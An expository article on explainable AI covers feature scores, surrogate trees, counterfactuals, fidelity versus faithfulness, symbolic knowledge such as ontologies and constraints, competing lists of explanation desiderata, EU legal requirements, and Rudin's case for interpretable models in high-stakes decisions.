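# What makes a good explanation of a machine-learning model, and how symbolic knowledge can help

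## What model explanations and symbolic knowledge are

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does, in terms a person can follow. Explainable artificial intelligence, or explainable AI, is the field that develops and tests such explanations. Its researchers have proposed many different lists of desiderata, the properties an explanation should have. Some researchers hold that a good explanation needs symbolic knowledge as well as statistics computed on the model. Symbolic knowledge is explicit knowledge, expressed in terms that people can read and a program can reason with.

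### Black-box models

Suppose a bank has records of past loan applicants. Each record lists the applicant's features, such as income, marital status, education and credit history, and whether the applicant was actually eligible for the loan. The bank trains a neural network on these records by adjusting the network's numerical weights so that its outputs match the recorded outcomes as often as possible. The trained network is a classifier, a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "eligible" or "not eligible".

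Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it rejected a particular applicant, because even in a small network each internal unit mixes many features and the output mixes all the units. A trained model is called a black-box model when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models that their owners keep secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool in the US justice system that estimates whether a person will be arrested again after release.

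A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), both the text of the regulation and the purposes of the underlying law require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

The bank could replace the network with a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls this transparent box design. Alternatively, the bank could keep the network unchanged and compute a post-hoc explanation, which is one produced after training. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the network rejected a particular applicant, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model, such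 as how it treats applicants in general.

### The main forms of explanation

**Feature scores.** A feature score is a number attached to one feature of one input. It is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Two methods from the 2010s, LIME and SHAP, made this form of explanation popular.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, starts from one input, say a rejected applicant. It generates thousands of altered copies, with some of the features removed, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original applicant. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

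L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the applicant x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words that could receive a score, so that a person could take in the result. They were explicit that a good fit near one input does not imply a good fit elsewhere: a feature can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all across the bank's customers.

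In LIME's original demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The scores revealed that the classifier had picked up an accidental pattern in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

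*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. In an invented case with two features, the network's average output across all applicants is a 60% chance of eligibility, but its output for one applicant is 20%. SHAP accounts for this 40-point gap by revealing the applicant's features one at a time. If credit history comes first, the expected output falls from 60 to 40, and income then lowers it to 20, so each feature accounts for 20 points. If income comes first, the expected output falls from 60 to 50, and credit history then lowers it to 20, so income accounts for 10 points and credit history for 30. SHAP averages over the two orderings, which gives credit history a score of −25 and income a score of −15, and these add up exactly to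 the gap.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only this division meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same. Exact scores take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty, so in practice programs approximate them.

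LIME and SHAP scores are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. To give a view of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a small set of representative predictions and showed the explanations for them.

**Surrogate trees and rules.** A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate a black-box model and shown in its place. A decision tree is a branching series of tests. A loan tree might test credit history, then income, and end each branch in "eligible" or "not eligible". Every path from the top of the tree to the end of a branch is an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has a credit history and earns more than a certain sum, then eligible". The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path an applicant follows can serve as a local one.

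Trepan, an algorithm from the mid-1990s, builds such trees. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. Trepan labels each training example with the network's output rather than the bank's records, because the tree has to imitate the network. At each branching point, it chooses a test that separates the network's two classes well. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples as it moves down the branches. Trepan avoids this by generating artificial applicants who meet the branch's conditions and obtaining the network's output for each. It stops when the remaining branches contain almost only one class or when the tree reaches a size limit, set to keep it readable.

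**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A program can find a counterfactual just by trying inputs and comparing outputs, without access to the model's internals.

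A counterfactual is local, so the next applicant will need a different one. Even a single applicant usually has several, because a smaller loan or a longer credit history might also have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change, but add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since it may involve features a person cannot alter. Finding the smallest change also requires a measure of distance, and they left the choice of that measure open.

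### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface that must be both an accurate proxy for the model and comprehensible to people. For a surrogate, the usual test of the first requirement is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. Accuracy is calculated the same way, but it compares a model's outputs with the true outcomes.

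An example with 100 applicants illustrates the difference. Its figures are close to those Confalonieri and colleagues obtained on a public loan dataset, where Trepan's tree had 92.75% fidelity and 82.43% accuracy, and the network had 85.98% accuracy.

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 80 | 5 |
| Network wrong | 2 | 13 |

The tree agrees with the network on 93 applicants, so its fidelity is 93%. Both classify 80 of these applicants correctly and 13 incorrectly. The tree matches the true outcome for 82 applicants, so its accuracy is 82%. A good explanation of the network should reproduce its mistakes, so the 13 shared errors count in the tree's favour, while the 2 applicants whom only the tree classifies correctly count against it.

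The two measures can differ much more, so a surrogate with high fidelity can still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The paper measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 on the network's outputs but only 0.67 on the real costs, where the network scored 0.87. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78.

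A surrogate with high fidelity can still disagree with the model on some inputs. For 7 of the 100 loan applicants, the tree reaches a different decision from the network, and applicants cannot tell whether they are among the seven. Rudin makes this point about a surrogate with 90% agreement. It is wrong for one input in ten, and a reader who cannot tell which inputs those are has reason to distrust all of its explanations.

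A surrogate with 100% fidelity can still lack faithfulness, which is the property of describing what the model used to reach its output. Suppose that the bank's records have one column for marital status and another for family relationship, and that the married applicants are exactly those entered as "husband" or "wife". If the network uses the relationship column and ignores marital status, a surrogate tree that tests marital status can match its output on every applicant, even though the network never used that feature. Comparing outputs would reveal the difference only for an impossible applicant, such as an unmarried husband.

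Rudin's own example is predicting rearrest. Most models that do this use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule based on race. A judge or defendant who thought the model used that rule would be mistaken about why it gave its score.

Treating fidelity as proof of faithfulness therefore assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stated this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and the marital-status tree is a counterexample to it. Low fidelity is still informative, because a surrogate that reaches a different decision from the network cannot correctly explain how the network reached its own.

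Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and observe that some authors use "fidelity" as a synonym. They also show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network accepts anyone with either a long credit history or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only credit history passes a test of *sufficiency*, because the network still accepts the applicant when that is the only feature kept. The same explanation fails a test of *comprehensiveness*, because the network also accepts the applicant when that feature is deleted.

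### Ontologies, knowledge graphs and constraints

Everything described so far comes from the model and its data. Neither contains the information that a husband is a married person, or that "male" and "female" are values of the same attribute. People already know these facts, and symbolic knowledge is a way to express them in a form a program can use.

An ontology is a set of logical statements that define the concepts of a domain and how they relate. Part of the loan ontology that Confalonieri and colleagues use as an illustration reads, in ordinary words:

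- Every LoanApplicant is a Person who has applied for some Loan.
- Male is a kind of Gender, and Female is a kind of Gender.
- Gender is a kind of Quality.

The ontology built for the experiments had 28 concepts and 65 logical statements. A program can use statements like these to draw conclusions that nobody entered. For example, if Ana is a LoanApplicant, the program can conclude that she is a Person and that she has applied for a loan.

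The statements also put concepts in order. One concept is *more general than* another when everything that falls under the second must also fall under the first, but not the other way round. Person is more general than LoanApplicant, since every loan applicant is a person but many people never apply for a loan. Gender is more general than Female, and Quality is more general than both. In many pairs, such as Person and Gender, neither concept is more general than the other. The order depends on the statements the ontology's makers chose to write, and other makers could describe the same domain in more or less detail. The order does not show how much weight the network gives to a feature.

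A knowledge graph is a store of facts as entities joined by named relations. Each fact has three parts, which *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) lists as subject, predicate and object. An example is

(Ana, hasApplied, Loan 12).

The ontology guaranteed that Ana had applied for some loan, and this fact identifies which one. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, make the same distinction between general statements about concepts and statements about individuals. In practice, an ontology supplies the concepts and relations used to express a graph's facts. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) found that some authors call any graph of entities and relationships a knowledge graph, while others also require an ontology and a program that derives new facts.

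A constraint is a statement that rules out some combinations of feature values. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses constraints in if-then form, such as "if Relationship = Husband then Status = Married", and a matching rule for wives. Its small example table, drawn from census-style records, has three marital statuses and four family relationships, giving twelve possible pairs. The two rules exclude four of these, including a husband who never married. An expert can write such rules by hand, but Yu and colleagues had a program extract them from the data. This is quicker but assumes that the data are trustworthy, because a pattern without exceptions in the records may have exceptions outside them.

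Constraints matter to explanation because many methods use artificial inputs. A program that varies features one by one, ignoring how they constrain each other, will test the network on impossible inputs, such as an unmarried husband, and the results will affect the explanation. Abductive explanations have the same problem. They name a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction for all values of the other features, including impossible combinations.

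### Where symbolic knowledge can enter

Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, sort the research by where the knowledge goes, and distinguish two points of entry: the explanation method and the machine-learning pipeline that produces the model. (They also cover work that runs in the opposite direction and derives new knowledge from explanations.)

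Adding symbolic knowledge to the explanation method leaves the network unchanged. Confalonieri and colleagues did this with Trepan Reloaded, a version of Trepan that favours tests on features tied to more general concepts in an ontology. The bank's decisions stay the same, but the tree that people read may become easier to follow while matching the network's behaviour less closely.

Building symbolic knowledge into the model itself can change its decisions. A neurosymbolic model, which combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, might use the network to classify an applicant's employment as stable or unstable and then apply written lending rules to that result. People can inspect the rules, which help determine the model's output, but the neural network still classifies the applicant's employment from the raw records.

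## How authors have listed and ranked the desiderata

Researchers have listed desiderata since expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules that human specialists had written. Most lists include properties of the explanation, such as fidelity or brevity. Others include what people hope to gain from an explanation, such as a fairer system or someone to hold accountable. Few authors rank the items on their lists.

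### Expert systems and rule extraction

*A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors could question MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised them on treating infections. The "why" command took a doctor up the chain of rules to the goal the program was working towards, and "how" took the doctor down the chain to see how the program had reached a goal. The resulting explanation was a trace of the rules the program had applied. Engineers could use the trace to check the program's reasoning, but it helped lay readers little, so later designers separated the explanation from the trace and adapted it to the reader.

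*Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (Swartout and Moore, 1993), written for people who build such systems, sets out five desiderata. Fidelity comes first, meaning that the explanation should represent what the program actually does. Users should be able to understand the explanation, and the program should contain enough knowledge to answer their questions. Explanations should also take little extra work to build and not slow the program down.

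A neural network has no written rules to report, so researchers tried to extract some. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) surveyed these techniques and judged the extracted rules on accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. They also sorted the techniques by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional techniques derive rules from the network's units and weights, while pedagogical techniques, such as Trepan, use only its inputs and outputs. Andrews and colleagues used "fidelity" to mean matching the network's outputs, whereas Swartout and Moore's "fidelity" is closer to faithfulness.

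### Lipton's critique and the survey of 2018

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some wanted users to trust a model, while others wanted to learn about causes, apply the model in new settings, inform a decision-maker or check for fairness. Lipton did not rank these aims. Some authors called a model interpretable because people could follow how it worked, and others because it came with a post-hoc explanation. A method can serve one aim and fail another, so "interpretable" means little until an author states the aim.

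In the same year, Guidotti and colleagues, computer scientists who wanted to classify the existing methods, put three desiderata first: interpretability, which they also call comprehensibility, accuracy and fidelity. After these, they list fairness, privacy, usability, reliability, robustness, causality, scalability and generality, which are mostly demands on the model rather than on its explanation. They say that how much explanation a person can use depends on time and expertise. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, whereas a loan officer may prefer a fuller one. None of the papers they reviewed reported a real experiment on how long people take to understand an explanation. Many used the size of the model as a stand-in, measured by the number of rules or the depth of the tree.

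### The seven desiderata of Confalonieri and colleagues

Confalonieri and colleagues end their history with seven desiderata for user-centred systems. The counterfactual, social and selective items draw on Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things to each other.

- Causal: the explanation shows how inputs relate to the output, or to one another. Few machine-learning explanations do this, and testing whether a reader has grasped the causes requires a causal model, which most learning algorithms do not provide.
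- Counterfactual: it shows why one outcome occurred instead of another.
- Social: explaining is an exchange, in which the explainer fits the information to the recipient's background and expertise.
- Selective: it contains what matters to this reader, since people do not expect the complete cause of an event. A doctor needs technical detail about a diagnosis that most patients do not.
- Transparent: it helps the reader understand the system's logic and notice when the system is wrong. It can also reveal information about the training data, so designers have to balance transparency against privacy.
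- Semantic: its terms come from an ontology, a knowledge graph or a similar network of concepts. A program can then reason with the explanation and make it more general or more detailed for different readers.
- Interactive: the reader can use it to revise what they knew before, and developers can feed the revised knowledge back into the model.

The paper does not rank its seven properties, and it warns that a universal list is hard to write because the properties often depend on the application domain. Fidelity is not one of the seven, although the paper discusses it as a measurement. It objects that fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate resembles the model, so a surrogate can score well without using any concept that means something to a person.

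### Two lists of twelve

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to compare how researchers evaluate explanations. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, they merged the properties they found in earlier literature into twelve, which they named Co-12 because each property's name begins with "Co".

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (it answers "why not?" or "what if?") and covariate complexity (its features are concepts people understand).
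- Presentation: compactness, composition (format and organisation) and confidence (information about probability).
- User: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) and controllability.

They want researchers to score a method on several properties instead of declaring it interpretable or not, but they do not say which property should take priority. They exclude running time and construction effort, which Swartout and Moore had included, because these do not directly affect the quality of the explanation.

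Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, compiled a different list of twelve desiderata for people to rate. The table shows roughly how these two lists correspond to the two earlier ones.

| What the explanation does | Guidotti and colleagues | Confalonieri and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes what the model in fact used | – | Transparent | Correctness | Faithfulness |
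| Gives the same outputs as the model | Fidelity | – | Output-completeness | Faithfulness |
| Covers all parts of the model's reasoning | – | – | Reasoning-completeness | Completeness |
| Stays similar for similar inputs | – | – | Continuity | Stability |
| Leaves out what is unnecessary | Interpretability, measured by size | Selective | Compactness | Compactness |
| Is easy to understand | Interpretability | – | Composition | Comprehensibility |
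| Uses concepts people know | – | Semantic | Covariate complexity | – |
| Shows why another outcome did not occur | – | Counterfactual | Contrastivity | – |
| Suits the particular reader | – | Social, selective | Context | Personalization |
| Lets the reader question or correct it | Usability | Interactive | Controllability | Interactivity |
| Agrees with what the reader knows | – | – | Coherence | Coherence |
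| States how certain the model is | – | – | Confidence | (Un)certainty |
| States its own limits | – | – | Confidence | Translucence |
| Helps the reader act | Usability | – | Context | Actionability |

Some names in the table refer to the same property. Continuity and stability are the same property, and Liao and colleagues note that some authors call it robustness. They also found that some authors call faithfulness fidelity or soundness, and call compactness parsimony.

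The opposite case, where one word is used for different properties, is harder to notice. Andrews and colleagues call extracted rules consistent if networks from different training sessions yield rules that classify new cases alike. Confalonieri and colleagues use "consistency" for rules that represent the underlying model precisely. In Co-12, it means that the same input always gets the same explanation. "Coherence" in Co-12 means agreement with people's background knowledge. *EXCODER* (2026), which uses Co-12 to evaluate explanations of time-series classifiers, instead tests coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree with each other, which they can do even when they contradict background knowledge.

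The meaning of "fidelity" varies just as much. Guidotti and colleagues measure it on a set of inputs. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition that requires an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately across its entire feature space. A bank that reads "high fidelity" in a supplier's brochure therefore needs to ask which inputs the supplier tested.

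### Desiderata as the demands of stakeholders

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people instead of explanations. In their account a desideratum is something a stakeholder wants from an AI system, and an explanation succeeds if it helps to satisfy that want. They searched more than 100 publications and extracted 29 desiderata, which they assigned to five classes of stakeholder:

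- Users, such as doctors and loan officers, want a usable system and the right amount of trust in it.
- Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to improve its performance.
- Affected parties, such as loan applicants and defendants, want fair and ethical treatment.
- Deployers, such as the manager who brings a diagnosis system into a hospital, want people to accept the system and want it to comply with the law.
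- Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable for mistakes.

One person can belong to several stakeholder classes. Langer and colleagues' assignment of desiderata to stakeholders is tentative, because they chose the stakeholder mostly by common sense when a publication did not name one. They also suspect that authors from different disciplines use the same term for different desiderata, or different terms for the same one.

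In Langer and colleagues' model, all of these demands depend on understanding. The method gives stakeholders information that helps them understand the system better, and only then can they judge whether it is fair, safe or usable. Because knowing that a system is unfair does not make it fair, Langer and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* satisfaction of a desideratum (being able to tell whether the system has the property) from *substantial* satisfaction (the system actually having it). An explanation can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but it often contributes to substantial satisfaction only indirectly, when somebody uses what they learned to repair the system.

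In 2021, there was little evidence that explanations deliver these benefits. Most of the publications only asserted a benefit. More papers addressed trust than any other benefit, but among those that tested it, two found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Some demands for explanations may also be unjustified. A job candidate may want to know why they scored badly on a selection test, but the answer could help later candidates game the test.

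This account explains why the lists differ but doesn't settle which property should rank first. That depends on whose demands should count, and a bank's developer and a rejected applicant may disagree about that.

### Surveys that asked people to rank

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 explainable-AI experts and 32 end users. They recruited the end users on Amazon's crowd-work site and screened them for experience with financial investments. Participants rated the importance of the twelve criteria from 1 to 5 in several situations: improving a model (experts only), assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it uses one's data, learning about a subject and auditing the model.

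Faithfulness had the highest average in both groups, 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among end users. Translucence and communication of uncertainty, which few explanation methods supported at the time, were close behind. Actionability was in the middle, while coherence, compactness and novelty were near the bottom. End users cared more than experts about personalization.

The ratings changed with the situation. For auditing, faithfulness rated highest, with a combined average of 4.66, and comprehensibility averaged only 3.60. For assessing what a model can do, comprehensibility rose to 4.24 and faithfulness fell to 4.10. Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for an explanation they can grasp quickly. The ratings only weakly support this, because faithfulness was still among the top criteria in that situation and participants could rate both "very important".

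The experts' relative ratings varied with the situation but not with the application (investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending). That seems to count against Confalonieri and colleagues' warning about domains, and suggests that purpose matters more. However, the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed real differences between applications. It also didn't include contesting a decision among its situations, so it cannot show what a rejected applicant would rate highest.

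*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) later asked non-specialists a similar question. Participants annotated a set of explanations and then ranked five qualities, placing trustworthiness and complexity high and objectivity significantly lower. The importance they gave a quality correlated only weakly with the importance they gave the question that measured it, which suggests that people's rankings of named qualities are a poor guide to what they look for in an actual explanation. For healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends that researchers who are unsure which properties to test start from the context of use.

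Researchers' priorities in practice differ from the experts' ratings. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only hand-picked examples as evidence and 22% included a user study. Papers that measured something usually measured one or two of the Co-12 properties, most often coherence and output-completeness, although the experts rated coherence among the lowest.

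*Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, surveyed researchers and practitioners and found that 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests coherence. Only 11.8% conducted user studies, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The survey may have attracted people who already found explanations useful.

### Lists from 2025 and 2026

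Recent authors have tried to fix flaws in these lists. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) distinguishes a property from the metrics meant to measure it. Its review of eleven surveys found that authors often introduce a metric without saying which property it is meant to measure, and seldom acknowledge that metrics disagree. It proposes a standard card for reporting both. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sorts explanations by source, depth and scope, so that a buyer can match an application's needs to what a technique can provide.

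*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds two desiderata into its definition of an explanation. It defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. An incorrect account would therefore not count as an explanation at all. This definition removes the temptation to trade correctness for clarity, but it would exclude most post-hoc methods, which are not guaranteed to be close to the model.

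For mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws its list from four philosophical accounts of explanation. It includes only "explanatory virtues", properties that reliably indicate truth, and excludes those that merely please or help a reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) considers explanations that a generative model writes for ordinary users. Even there, plausibility cannot make up for a lack of fidelity. When the generative model works alone, however, fidelity requires that its claims be traceable to the evidence and domain knowledge it drew on, and they need not describe the model's own computation.

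### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed for years about how much that covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered part of the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated the customer's credit. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment.

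The ruling requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but not to disclose its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The customer should be able to see which personal data the company used. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The ruling thus requires comprehensibility and a form of actionability, the ability to contest a decision. It also requires faithfulness, because a clear account of a procedure the company did not apply would not satisfy it.

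*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can demand these from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, a list that includes employment, education and access to essential services. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations, too, must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

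As of December 2026, it is unclear whether a rejected borrower can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, then postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponed rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so the article appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk are not yet in effect.

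### Conflicts between desiderata

Designers need to rank the properties of a good explanation because some of them conflict by definition. A complete explanation of a large network cannot be compact. If a bank's model treats two nearly identical applicants differently, a faithful explanation must also differ between them, so it is not stable.

Coherence conflicts with faithfulness whenever the model has learned a rule that makes no sense. For example, LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". A person who judges explanations by whether they make sense would rate this one poorly, even though the fault was in the classifier. Nauta and colleagues add that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or the explanation method, and that one cannot tell which by inspection alone.

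Making an explanation more actionable can reduce wider understanding, at least in one experiment. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults, in four groups of 100, to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit. The first test had two questions on how to change their application, and the second had two on predicting the effect of other changes. People who saw counterfactuals averaged 1.05 correct answers on the first test, against 0.49 for people with no explanation. On the second test they did worse than people with no explanation, 0.56 against 0.78, possibly because the counterfactuals drew their attention to the two features they could change. People who saw a simple points system that was itself the decision rule did best on both tests, with 1.36 and 1.22. The bank in the experiment could therefore have avoided this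 conflict by using a model that people can read. The experiment covered only one loan case, with two questions per test.

Philosophers of science face the same difficulty with scientific explanations. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes their suggestion that the virtues of an explanation trade off against each other and that perhaps no weighting of them is privileged. Shanklin and colleagues look to the particular case for grounds to weight them: what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require it to disclose and what purpose the disclosure serves. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in refusal notices. A lender that must state the actual basis of a refusal has a legal reason to put faithfulness above brevity. A developer looking for a bug has no such duty but still needs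 faithfulness, because a misleading explanation would lead them to fix the wrong thing.

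## The view that fidelity comes first

People usually want an explanation because they cannot check the model in any other way. An inaccurate explanation may do little harm if the model is sound. But if the model relies on a defendant's race, or on an accident in its training data, an explanation that attributes its output to something more sensible hides the fault from the person looking for it. Inaccurate explanations are therefore most misleading when the model is faulty, which is when people most need an explanation. This is the main argument for ranking fidelity above every other quality of an explanation.

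Most people who make the argument mean faithfulness, but some mean fidelity, which is easier to measure. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), d'Avila Garcez and Lamb recall that researchers who extracted rules from early neural networks always reported fidelity. They complain that many later methods dropped the measure, so an explanation that seems excellent may be wrong about the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

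Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, developers can train a second program on human-written explanations and have it produce a sentence for each of the model's decisions. The sentences will sound like human reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads such an explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

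Some researchers who put fidelity first conclude that they should not use human judgement to test whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell by reading an explanation that it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. These researchers also reject scoring explanations against correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

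An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted content words more and so make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model relied on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a system built to be plausible is designed to convince people even when it is wrong.

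Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that people rely on unfaithful explanations all the time. The reasons human experts give often do not match how they actually reached their judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions with the help of an AI system. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the system. With the maps, they were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

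The imaginary punctuation system shows why this result cannot settle whether the maps were faithful. The result still benefits patients, and a hospital that wants fewer missed lesions can measure that directly. A court reviewing a decision needs to know the actual reason for it, so it cannot rely on a measure of outcomes instead. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people defer to the system more, or made the human and the AI perform worse together than they did without explanations.

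Jacovi and Goldberg themselves raise a second difficulty. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and critics can therefore refute almost any method with a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or particular regions of inputs. They leave open how to measure those degrees and how much faithfulness is enough.

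### Rudin's case against separate explanations

Rudin draws the more radical conclusion from the same difficulty that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so one could use it and discard the original. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly.

The main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors that people enter from a survey. If they make a typing error in 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for:

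- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The short rule list and COMPAS had similar accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see that the rule list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

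An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is hard in general, but CORELS finished it in under a minute on the Florida data.

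Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on deployers and predicts that they would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions.

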